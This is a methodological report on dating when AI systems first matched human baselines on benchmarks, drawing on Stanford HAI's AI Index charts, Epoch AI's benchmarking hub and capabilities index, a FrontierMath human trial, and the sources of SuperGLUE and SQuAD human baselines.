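The years in a list like this are not always the years when AI first matched people. The 2017 edition put ImageNet under 2016 because the best error rate had fallen below 3% by then, compared with about 5% for people. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI gave 2015 as the year AI first matched people on ImageNet. Both dates can be right, since an error rate can fall below 5% in one year and below 3% in the next.

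The 2017 edition also had separate graphs for benchmarks such as ImageNet and SQuAD, with a horizontal line for human performance. The 2026 edition still uses this format. Its graph for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a line at 81.2% for expert validators, and its graph for GAIA, which tests AI assistants on everyday research questions, has one at 92%. These graphs are usually better for dating a crossing than the combined chart, because they show raw scores and sometimes use shorter intervals. The GAIA graph, for example, plots monthly scores, which rise from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September.

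The separate graphs can still miss a crossing. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that no model had reached the human baseline of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos. The scores come from the benchmark's own leaderboard. The only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the graph are GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. The graph leaves out those companies' 2025 models, so it shows only that no model on that leaderboard had reached the baseline.

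Other scores come from company papers, blog posts and product releases, and the AI Index team assumes they are accurate. The team notes in the same chapter that some models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported. If an inflated company score is the first to pass a human baseline, the crossing date will be too early.

### How the combined chart works

On the combined chart of recent editions, the height of a benchmark's line in a given year is

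percentage of human baseline = 100 × (best AI score that year ÷ human baseline)

OSWorld can serve as an example because Stanford HAI gives both the human and model scores. The benchmark has 369 tasks that a person would do on a computer, such as editing files or using several applications together. Computer science students solved 72.35% of them, and the best model of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 66.3%. The model's position on the chart should be 100 × 66.3 ÷ 72.35, or 91.6%. That is 8.4 points below the human line, while the raw scores differ by about 6 percentage points.

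The table applies the same formula to two more benchmarks. MMMU has college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, tables and other images.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | Best AI score, 2025 | Percentage of baseline | Highest possible percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 72.35% | 66.3% | 91.6% | 138.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 93.0% | 114.5% | 123.2% |
| MMMU | 88.6% | 87.6% | 98.9% | 112.9% |

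These percentages assume that the combined chart uses the same human baselines as the separate graphs, which is doubtful for MMMU. The summary of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists multimodal reasoning among the areas where models "meet or exceed" human baselines. But on the separate MMMU graph, the best score as of February 2026 was 88.2%, just under the 88.6% line for the best human expert. A lower baseline, such as a typical expert's score, would explain the discrepancy and give MMMU an earlier crossing date.

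The start of a line can also be uncertain. In the text of the 2026 chapter, OSWorld scores rise "from roughly 12%", but in the online description of its graph they rise from about 5% in 2024. Those starting points are 17% and 7% of the human baseline. The difference doesn't affect the date at which AI reaches 100%, but it could matter for estimating when AI first crossed a low human level.

A reader who has a low human score from another source can add it to the chart as a second line at 100 × L ÷ H, where L is the low score and H is the baseline. On the invented benchmark from the start of this report, where untrained people scored 60% and experts 90%, the expert line is at 100% and the untrained line is at 66.7%. The traversal time is the time an AI line takes to rise from the lower human line to the upper one, to the nearest year or so.

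### Yearly dates

Each line has one point per year, so a crossing in January looks the same on the chart as one in December. If AI reached L in 2015 and H in 2020, the traversal took between four and six years. In general, when the two crossing years are *n* years apart, the true time is between *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 years.

An uncertainty of a year either way is tolerable for chess, where the traversal took decades, but it is a serious problem for recent benchmarks. If the two crossings fall in neighbouring years, the traversal could have taken anywhere from a few days to almost two years.

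A reader also can't get a more exact date from where a sloping line crosses the 100% mark. On the invented benchmark, which has no record in 2019, a line from the 2018 point to the 2020 point would cross 100% during 2019, but no system reached the expert level until 2020.

The year in which AI passes a human baseline sometimes depends on how results are dated. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond, scoring 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI announced o3 that December but released it in April 2025. If only released models count, the crossing falls in 2025.

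The commentary in the 2026 chapter can also mislead on this point. It lists GPQA Diamond among the benchmarks on which AI has reached or approached the human level "since last year's report". A reader could take this to mean that the crossing happened in 2025, but the chapter's own section on the benchmark dates it to late 2024.

### High baselines and hidden errors

On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the higher the human baseline, the less a system can exceed it. A perfect system reaches 105.3% of the baseline (100 ÷ 95) if people score 95%, and 200% if they score 50%. A line that levels off at 105% may represent a system that has stopped making mistakes, while a line at 130% may represent one that still fails about a third of the tasks. Comparing how far two lines rise above the baseline therefore doesn't show on which benchmark AI is further ahead of people.

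A percentage of the baseline can also be a poor measure of the difference in performance. The best GPQA Diamond score of 2025 was 14.5% above the experts' score. The experts got 18.8% of the questions wrong and the AI system got 7% wrong, so the system made 63% fewer errors.

The ratio of AI accuracy to human accuracy can rise by the same amount even when error rates fall by very different amounts. For example, on one hypothetical benchmark, people score 50% and AI improves from 50% to 55%. On another, people score 90% and AI improves from 90% to 99%. Both lines on the chart rise from 100% to 110% of the human baseline, but the AI error rate falls by a tenth on the first benchmark, from 50% to 45%, and by nine tenths on the second, from 10% to 1%.

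The slopes of these lines are therefore a poor basis for estimating a rate of progress. The date when a line crosses the human baseline is safer to use, because dividing every score by the same baseline doesn't change which system reaches it first.

Low scores on the chart are also hard to compare across benchmarks, because random guessing earns more on some than on others. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25% right, which is 31% of the expert baseline. Random actions on OSWorld would complete almost no tasks. To compare early progress, a researcher would first have to subtract the score expected from guessing.

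### Changes in the choice of benchmarks

In the 2024 edition, the team chose one benchmark for each of nine tasks. The 2026 chart has eleven benchmarks, six of which also appear on the 2024 chart. The last column of the table below gives the year AI crossed the human baseline, as stated in the text of the two editions. Where AI had not yet crossed it, the column gives the last year for which the editions report that.

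| Benchmark | What it tests | 2024 chart | 2026 chart | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | Image classification | Yes | Yes | 2015 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Basic reading comprehension | Yes | No | 2017 |
| VQA | Questions about images | Yes | Yes | 2020 |
| aNLI | Choosing a likely explanation | Yes | No | 2021 |
| SuperGLUE | English language understanding | Yes | Yes | None stated |
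| SQuAD 2.0 | Harder reading comprehension | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Not by 2023 |
| VCR | Common sense about images | Yes | No | Not by 2023 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | No | Yes | 2024 |
| MMMU | College questions with images | No | Yes | None stated |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | No | Yes | None stated |
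| OSWorld | Using a computer | No | Yes | Not by 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | No | Yes | Not by 2025 |

The 2026 chart omits SQuAD 1.1 and aNLI, two of the four benchmarks with crossing years in the 2024 text, so a reader with only the newest edition cannot check those years against its chart. It also omits VCR, on which AI was still below the human baseline in 2023, the last year on the 2024 chart. The two charts therefore give no crossing date for VCR, and the reader has to look at the 2025 edition or the benchmark's own leaderboard.

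A table in the 2024 edition lists 15 benchmarks that were featured in 2023 but no longer have their own coverage, and a footnote names four more. The team removed some because they were saturated, and others because they had no new record or researchers had lost interest in them. Scores on 12 of the 15 in the table had not improved since 2022. The largest gain among the other three was 1.9%, on Kvasir-SEG, which tests whether a system can outline polyps in medical images.

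Some benchmarks stayed on the combined chart after they were retired from the report's detailed coverage. ImageNet, SuperGLUE, VQA and aNLI are in the 2024 table of retired benchmarks but still have lines on that year's combined chart. ImageNet, SuperGLUE and VQA were still on the chart in 2026.

Stanford HAI notes that stagnant benchmark scores can mean either that AI has stopped improving or that researchers have moved to harder problems. In the second case, the best current models may never have been tested on the old benchmark, and its recorded scores understate what AI can do. This makes little difference once AI has passed the highest human level being tracked, because later scores cannot change that crossing date. If researchers move on before then, the recorded date may be years too late or missing altogether.

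The figures for retired benchmarks can also come from different years or metrics. The 2024 table shows no improvement since 2022 for VQA, SuperGLUE or Kinetics-400, a test of recognising actions in video, but the labels on their lines in a graph on the next page show gains of 1.84%, 0.11% and 4.47%. This is probably because the lines end before 2023 and the labels give the gain in the last year with data. For ImageNet, the table and graph both show a gain of 1.54% in top-1 accuracy, whereas the combined chart uses top-5.

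The changing selection also affects any average calculated across the chart. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current AI systems, which are much stronger than those that first attempted ImageNet. A new benchmark's record therefore often starts when AI is already partway through the human range, and shows only the end of the traversal. An average of the times on the 2026 chart could suggest that progress had sped up even if full traversals took as long as before.

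### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known figure from the 2026 chart, for SWE-bench Verified, is the easiest to misread. SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a fault or requested change, and the model has to write a patch that works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller version whose tasks people had checked. "Verified" refers to this checking and does not mean that people took the test to provide a human baseline.

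In the chapter on technical performance, Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Stanford HAI is describing the combined chart here, so both figures should be percentages of a human baseline. It states this explicitly in the summary at the front of the full report, where it adds the words "of meeting the human baseline".

The raw scores in the same chapter are much lower. Its timeline of model releases lists about 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, at least 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and about 76.3% for GPT-5.1 in November. On the separate SWE-bench graph, Claude 4.5 Opus led in February 2026, solving 76.8% of the tasks.

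Several news outlets omitted the human baseline. Stark Insider's *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that "scores climbed from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a single year". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) also says that performance jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent. OODAloop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* has the sentence from Stanford's summary without the words about the baseline. A person who relied on any of these could conclude that AI had almost saturated the benchmark in 2025, and would then date the crossing of every human level to that year or earlier.

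The chapter does not give a human baseline for SWE-bench Verified, and the separate graph has no human line. The technical appendix explains where the team gets its benchmark scores but lists no human baselines.

The chapter describes AI as close to, but still below, the human level on this benchmark, which makes it possible to estimate the baseline. If "close to 100%" means at least 95% of the baseline, and the best raw score of 2025 was 77.2%, the baseline would be between 77.2% and about 81% (77.2 ÷ 0.95). It would be higher if the team used a higher company-reported score for 2025.

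No obvious human figure falls in that range. The patches that human programmers originally wrote for these tasks pass the automatic tests, which would suggest a baseline of 100%. The best AI score of 2025 would then appear at 77% on the chart, well short of "close to 100%". *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a stricter measure. The software projects' maintainers reviewed patches, including the original human ones, and accepted 68% of the human patches. A baseline of 68% would put AI at about 114%, which contradicts the chapter's statement that it was still below the human level. The comparison would also be unfair, because the AI scores come from automatic tests and not from maintainers' reviews.

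The line's 2024 value conflicts with the score the AI Index reported earlier, whatever the human baseline is. The baseline cancels out when one point on the line is divided by another. So if the line rose from 60% in 2024 to between 95% and 100% in 2025, the best raw score of 2024 would be about 60% to 63% of the best raw score of 2025. The 2025 score was 77.2%, which implies 46% to 49% for 2024. But the previous edition of the AI Index, published in 2025, gave the best score of 2024 as 71.7%.

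That 71.7% was o3's result, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 along with the model's GPQA score. The 2026 edition may have left it out because o3 was not yet available to the public. If so, the edition treats the same announcement inconsistently, because it uses o3's GPQA score to date the GPQA Diamond crossing to 2024. If the starting point were 71.7% and the baseline between 77% and 81%, the rise during 2025 would have been from about 90% of the human level to nearly 100%, which is roughly 10 points instead of the well-known jump of about 40.

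Differences in test conditions could explain part of the gap. A SWE-bench score depends on both the model and the software that lets it read files, run commands and try again. For its separate graph, the AI Index team used only results from one standard version of this software, whereas companies usually report results from their own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that model performance improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its software, test environments and limits on output length in February 2026. A line that takes its 2024 point from one setup and its 2025 point from another would partly reflect the change of setup.

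This chart should not be used to assign SWE-bench Verified a human crossing date until the baseline is known. The raw scores can still be compared with a human level from another source if the people and the AI systems were graded in the same way.

Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter also reports that a review found invalid questions at rates from 2% on a set of MMLU mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The axis of the accompanying graph is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. On that reading, 21 of the 50 GSM8K questions picked out by a fault-finding method were invalid, which is weak evidence of the rate across the whole benchmark. The difference matters because if 42% of all GSM8K questions were invalid, the highest meaningful score would be far below 100%, and a human baseline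 near the top would make little sense.

### Getting the numbers behind the charts

The 2024 and 2026 editions both link to a public Google Drive folder with the data behind their charts. For the combined chart, this data is a better starting point than measuring the height of a line in the PDF. A reader needs the raw score and human baseline behind each percentage. If a file contains only the scaled values, dividing a known raw score by its percentage gives the implied baseline, as in the SWE-bench example. Two or three points from the same line should imply the same baseline. If they don't, the team has probably mixed sources or changed the baseline.

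Researchers should keep the folders from older editions, because a benchmark dropped from the newest chart may appear only in an earlier one. They should also compare the overlapping years before joining two editions, because the best score for a given year can rise or fall from one edition to the next, as the o3 result shows.

The AI Index sometimes relies on the other databases. Its 2026 graphs for GPQA Diamond, OSWorld and FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems) use data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own tables are the better source for these benchmarks, since the AI Index reduces them to one point per year.

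## Epoch AI's benchmarking data

Epoch AI runs many benchmarks itself, while the other three databases mostly collected other people's scores. This makes Epoch's scores easier to compare across models. However, the data covers little before 2023 and has no standard place for human scores, so users usually have to find L and H elsewhere.

### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI launched the hub with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because both were easy to run, widely used and not yet saturated. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the index that combines the hub's scores. The hub probably holds somewhat more of both, because the index excludes models with few scores, models released before 2023 and benchmarks that use Elo-style ratings.

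| Origin of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | OSWorld, ARC-AGI-1, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Developers' own reports | 14 | MMLU, SuperGLUE, GSM8K |

The first row counts the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath's two parts separately, so there are really 57 different tests.

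Epoch AI relies on the maintainers of outside leaderboards to check the results. Developers' reports carry a further risk, since a company can publish only the scores that make its model look good. Epoch AI added these reports mainly because the index needed some older, easier benchmarks.

Whether AI appears to have reached a human level can depend on who ran the test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI's runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. If the human level were 60%, the model would have reached it only by Anthropic's figure. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings, but can't say which ones because developers often don't publish theirs. A record history should therefore use scores from a single evaluator wherever possible.

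### Settings and repeated runs

Epoch AI runs its tests with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK government. On GPQA Diamond and its mathematics competition tests, it asks each model to reason step by step and gives no worked examples. It leaves the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, at the developer's default.

A model's score varies randomly from run to run. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, then publishes the average and its standard error. Even the average can reach a human level by chance. If a model's true score is 2 points below the level and the standard error is 3 points, the model has about a one in four chance of appearing to reach it. If several models are just below the level, one of them will quite likely appear to reach it too early.

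Other features of the tests make models look worse than they are. A model gets no credit on GPQA Diamond unless it writes its answer in the required format. Three weak models scored 13% to 15% for this reason, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Failed connections can also count as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on the main part of FrontierMath, but 7% of its attempts had failed for technical reasons, so its score could have been as high as 17%. These errors can delay a crossing date, especially at the low end of the human range.

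The settings also change over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) for each FrontierMath problem, because models were increasingly running out. It reran only some recent, strong models, so a FrontierMath record can mix scores from both setups.

For most of its own tests, Epoch AI publishes a log of each question, the model's answer and the score. For FrontierMath, it publishes logs only for the public problems.

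### Files, fields and dates

The simplest way to get the data is to download a ZIP file of plain tables. Epoch AI's *Use this data* (2024) warns that these tables lose some of the links between records, such as those between a score and details of the model. Epoch AI also keeps two online tables in Airtable, a database service, one for its own runs and one for outside results. The table of outside results gives the source of each score. Epoch AI's licence for its own data requires only attribution, while outside data keeps its original terms.

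Programmers can read the Airtable data with a Python library called *epochai*, after making their own copy of the database. One of its functions prints a benchmark's record history, showing which model performed best over time.

A typical row in one of Epoch AI's tables lists GPT-5 nano with its reasoning set to "high", a FrontierMath score of 0.08 (8%) and a publication date of 7 August 2025. A model can have several rows because Epoch AI tests different reasoning settings.

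A result's publication date is the model's release date, not the test date. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that each result links to a record with the model's release date. GPT-4's results, for example, are dated 14 March 2023, twenty months before the hub opened. Dating results by release lets Epoch AI fill in earlier parts of the performance history by testing older models later. For o3, Epoch AI uses the release on 16 April 2025 rather than the earlier announcement.

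### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale, even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises around that point.

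Suppose an easier benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a harder one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. GPT-4's expected score on the easier benchmark is σ(3 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−1.2), or 23%. The same formula gives the other scores.

| Model | Ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% | 1% |
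| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 26% |
| Invented later model | 3.00 | 95% | 50% |

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. A computer starts with rough values for all of them and adjusts them together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. If the later model had been tested only on the harder benchmark, its score of 50% would still be enough to predict a score of about 95% on the easier one.

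Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method depends heavily on different models having scores on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, at zero and its slope at one.

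The current index uses the same formula on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer fitting method that also gives a range of plausible values for each model. GPT-4's estimate is about 126, with a 90% range from 121 to 130. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026) put GPT-6 Astra first at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

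Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and, where it knows how many questions are faulty, the highest achievable score counts as 100%. Human scores must be rescaled the same way before they can be compared with these scores. For example, Stanford HAI's figure of 81.2% for experts on GPQA Diamond becomes about 75% when random guessing counts as 0%.

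Even if AI ability grows at a steady rate, traversal times can differ greatly between benchmarks because their slopes differ. The index assigns the same difficulty to WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. But a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. In Epoch AI's frontier series, the best model's value rose by about 11 points a year between March 2023 and June 2026. At that average pace, going from 20% to 80% would take about three years on WeirdML and fourteen months on ARC-AGI. Those would be the traversal times if the low and high human levels were 20% and 80% on both benchmarks.

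The index can help estimate a missing score, but not precisely enough to date a close crossing. A single ability value doesn't capture models' different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the expected scores were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The index values also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index, so researchers who use them should save a dated copy.

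### Where the human scores are

Epoch AI's library has record types for models, tasks, scores, organisations and test runs, but none for people. The index uses only model scores, although outside researchers have tried to add human groups to it. Users therefore normally have to look up human baselines and enter them separately.

The human results for FrontierMath are in an article and a linked spreadsheet. Users can take human figures for GPQA Diamond and OSWorld from the AI Index, but those figures have their own sources and test conditions. Users should also check the outside results for rows that report human performance, like those on Papers with Code.

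METR Time Horizons is different because human performance is part of the metric. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the tasks usually take people. A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model scores as well as a person on a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't by itself give a crossing date.

### The human trial on FrontierMath

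Epoch AI ran its own human trial as a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Participants were either mathematics undergraduates with exceptional records or specialists who had or were working towards a higher degree. Most teams had about equal numbers of each.

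The teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could write code and use the internet, but not generative AI or help from outsiders. Seven problems were accessible to strong undergraduates. The other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI chose to suit the specialists. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150 each.

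The teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved five problems (22%), all of which at least one team had also solved.

The average probably understates how well a fully qualified team would do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined figure is based on up to eight human attempts at each problem, while the AI system had one. Epoch AI judged that human performance on these problems was between the two figures, at about 20% to 30%.

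The competition also had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark. Research-level (Tier 3) problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the benchmark, while graduate-level (Tier 2) problems made up 13% of the competition and 40% of the benchmark. Epoch AI therefore calculated a score for each tier and weighted the scores by each tier's share of the full benchmark.

| | Average team | All teams combined | o4-mini-medium |
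|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| Reweighted to the full benchmark | About 30% | 52% | About 37% |
| Measured on the full benchmark | Not tested | Not tested | 19% |

Epoch AI rounded the reweighted human figures to a baseline of 30% to 50%, but it had doubts about the method because it gave o4-mini-medium about twice its real score on the full benchmark (last column). This may be because the easier competition problems were unusually easy for their tiers. If the human figures are too high by the same factor, the range should be roughly 15% to 27%.

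The sample is also very small. Only three competition problems came from Tier 2, but they carry 40% of the weight. Solving one more of them therefore raises a team's reweighted score by 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for one more Tier 3 problem.

More time might have raised the human scores considerably. If a team divided up the problems, it had 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time per problem, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours.

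The 30% and 50% figures should not serve as L and H because they come from two ways of counting the same people's answers, not from a weaker and a stronger group. They also describe teams, and a person working alone would probably score lower.

Each figure can still give a rough crossing date. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in early 2026, then a record. So AI had passed the reweighted average team by late 2025 and roughly matched the combined teams a few months later. If the lower range of 15% to 27% is used instead, o4-mini-medium was already above the average team in April 2025, with a score of 19%.

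OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On Tier 4, an extra set of exceptionally hard problems, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Because the two differences go in opposite directions, there is little evidence that access helped.

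Faulty problems are a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after people had checked the results, Epoch AI released a second version that fixed or removed 42% of the problems. If the 23 competition problems had errors at the same rate, about ten were faulty. The human scores apply only to the old version.

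AI has progressed very fast since then. On the old version of Tier 4, Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, although connection problems affected 8 of its 48 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, as 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. This is 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated. Later that month the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

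The human competition used no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human baseline for Tier 4. AI had reached 97.6% on Tier 4 by September 2026. If a future trial puts the human level at or below that score, AI had reached the human level by that date.

### Crossings before 2023

Epoch AI's data starts too late to cover most of the best-known cases of AI crossing the human baseline. Its list of 59 benchmarks includes none of the four on which the AI Index shows AI crossing that baseline in 2021 or earlier: ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, VQA and aNLI. Adversarial NLI, which is on the list, is a different test from aNLI.

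The list includes some older benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE and MMLU, but their scores come from developers' reports. The index also excludes models from before 2023 because Epoch AI has too little data on them. These records may therefore give only an upper bound on the dates of early crossings.

Epoch AI can fill some of these gaps by testing old models now, but only if it can still run them. It has no results of its own for Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, two large language models that their developers used only internally. It also tests only the versions of models trained to follow instructions or chat, which excludes many earlier language models.

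## Tracing a human baseline to its source

Databases usually list a human baseline without explaining how it was obtained. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English, both have a human baseline of 89.8%, but the two figures were obtained differently. Most of SuperGLUE's comes from crowd workers, people who do small online jobs for pay. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates its figure from exam statistics and guesses rather than from people's scores on the benchmark. A reader can learn this only from the original papers.

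### The procedure

Start with the figure in the database and follow its citation to the paper where it first appeared. This can take more than one step, since half of SuperGLUE's human scores come from earlier papers. Check that the figure uses the same metric as the AI scores and covers the same version and subset of the benchmark. Then write down:

1. who the people were and how the researchers recruited them
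2. how many took part, and how many answered each question
3. what training they had
4. how much time they had, which tools they could use and what they earned
5. which questions they saw: the whole test, a random sample or a selection
6. how the researchers combined their answers
7. whether the figure is measured, estimated or assumed

A human baseline is measured if it comes from people who took all or part of the benchmark, estimated if it comes from other data, and assumed if it comes from someone's judgement.

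Time limits can change what a score means. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that human experts scored only 53.7% on LongBench v2, a test about very long documents, but they had just 15 minutes. Whether the baseline is an average or a best score matters as much. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described its o1 model as competitive with human experts on MMMU, a college-level test with images, at 78.2%. The AI Index uses the best expert's score of 88.6% as its human baseline, which no model had reached by February 2026, seventeen months after OpenAI's claim.

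A database can misdescribe how a human baseline was measured, so the description needs to be checked against the original paper. People set the human baseline for SQuAD, the Stanford reading test, by highlighting answers in a passage, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) states that they answered multiple-choice questions. If a baseline can't be traced to a source, as with the AI Index's figure for SWE-bench Verified, it should not be used to date a crossing.

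### Six benchmarks traced

| Benchmark | Human figure | Whom it represents | Questions answered | How answers were combined | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 89.8% | Mostly crowd workers | Mostly samples of 100 to 500 per task | Mostly majority votes | Measured |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.2% F1 | Crowd workers | Whole test set | One person's answer per question | Measured |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.5% F1 | Crowd workers | Whole test set | Majority vote | Measured |
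| VQA | 83.3% | Crowd workers | Whole test set | Average agreement with other workers | Measured |
| MATH | 90% | One olympiad gold medallist | 20 at random | One person's score | Measured |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | Experts who checked the questions | 198, selected using experts' answers | Not stated in the AI Index | Measured |
| MMLU | 89.8% | Exam takers at the 95th percentile | Real exams | Combined across exams | Estimated, partly assumed |

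*SuperGLUE* (2019) used crowd workers for its human baseline on four of its eight tasks. Workers practised on up to 30 examples, and those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median could move on to the real questions. They answered 100 random questions per task, except on a pronoun test, where they answered every question. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

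A majority vote is usually more accurate than a typical voter. If five people each have an 80% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but a majority-vote score still measures the panel's accuracy rather than one person's.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) documents the various methods researchers used to get the other four scores. On a test of word meanings, researchers averaged individual scores and got 80%. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, they used five-person votes and got 93.6%. Where researchers reported pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay led to worse answers.

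One low human score can reduce the overall baseline. On MultiRC, a reading test, people's combined answers scored 81.8% on one metric and 51.9% on another, for an average of 66.9%. If that average had been 80%, SuperGLUE's human baseline would have been 91.4% instead of 89.8%.

Declerck and colleagues mainly complain that people answered only a small part of most tests, while AI systems answered everything. A small random sample doesn't favour either side, but it makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, crowd workers scored 89% on 100 questions, so their score on the full test could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 94%. The five leading AI systems in the comparison scored 90.5% to 92.4%, which is within that range, so these figures can't show whether AI had passed the crowd workers.

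SuperGLUE also left out tasks on which AI had already beaten its crowd workers, such as a paraphrase test where an AI system scored 91.9% and people scored 84%. A list of crossing dates taken from its tasks therefore omits some of the earliest crossings.

**SQuAD.** The human baseline changed with each version of the test, and so did the method.

| Version | Exact match | F1 | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
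| 1.0, development set | 80.3% | 90.5% | One worker's |
| 1.0, test set | 77.0% | 86.8% | One worker's |
| 1.1, test set | 82.3% | 91.2% | One worker's |
| 2.0, test set | 86.9% | 89.5% | Majority vote |

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected at least three answers to each question and treated the second as the human attempt and the rest as correct answers. An AI system could match any of the answers, while the human attempt had one fewer to match. Most human "errors" were differences over how many words to include, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

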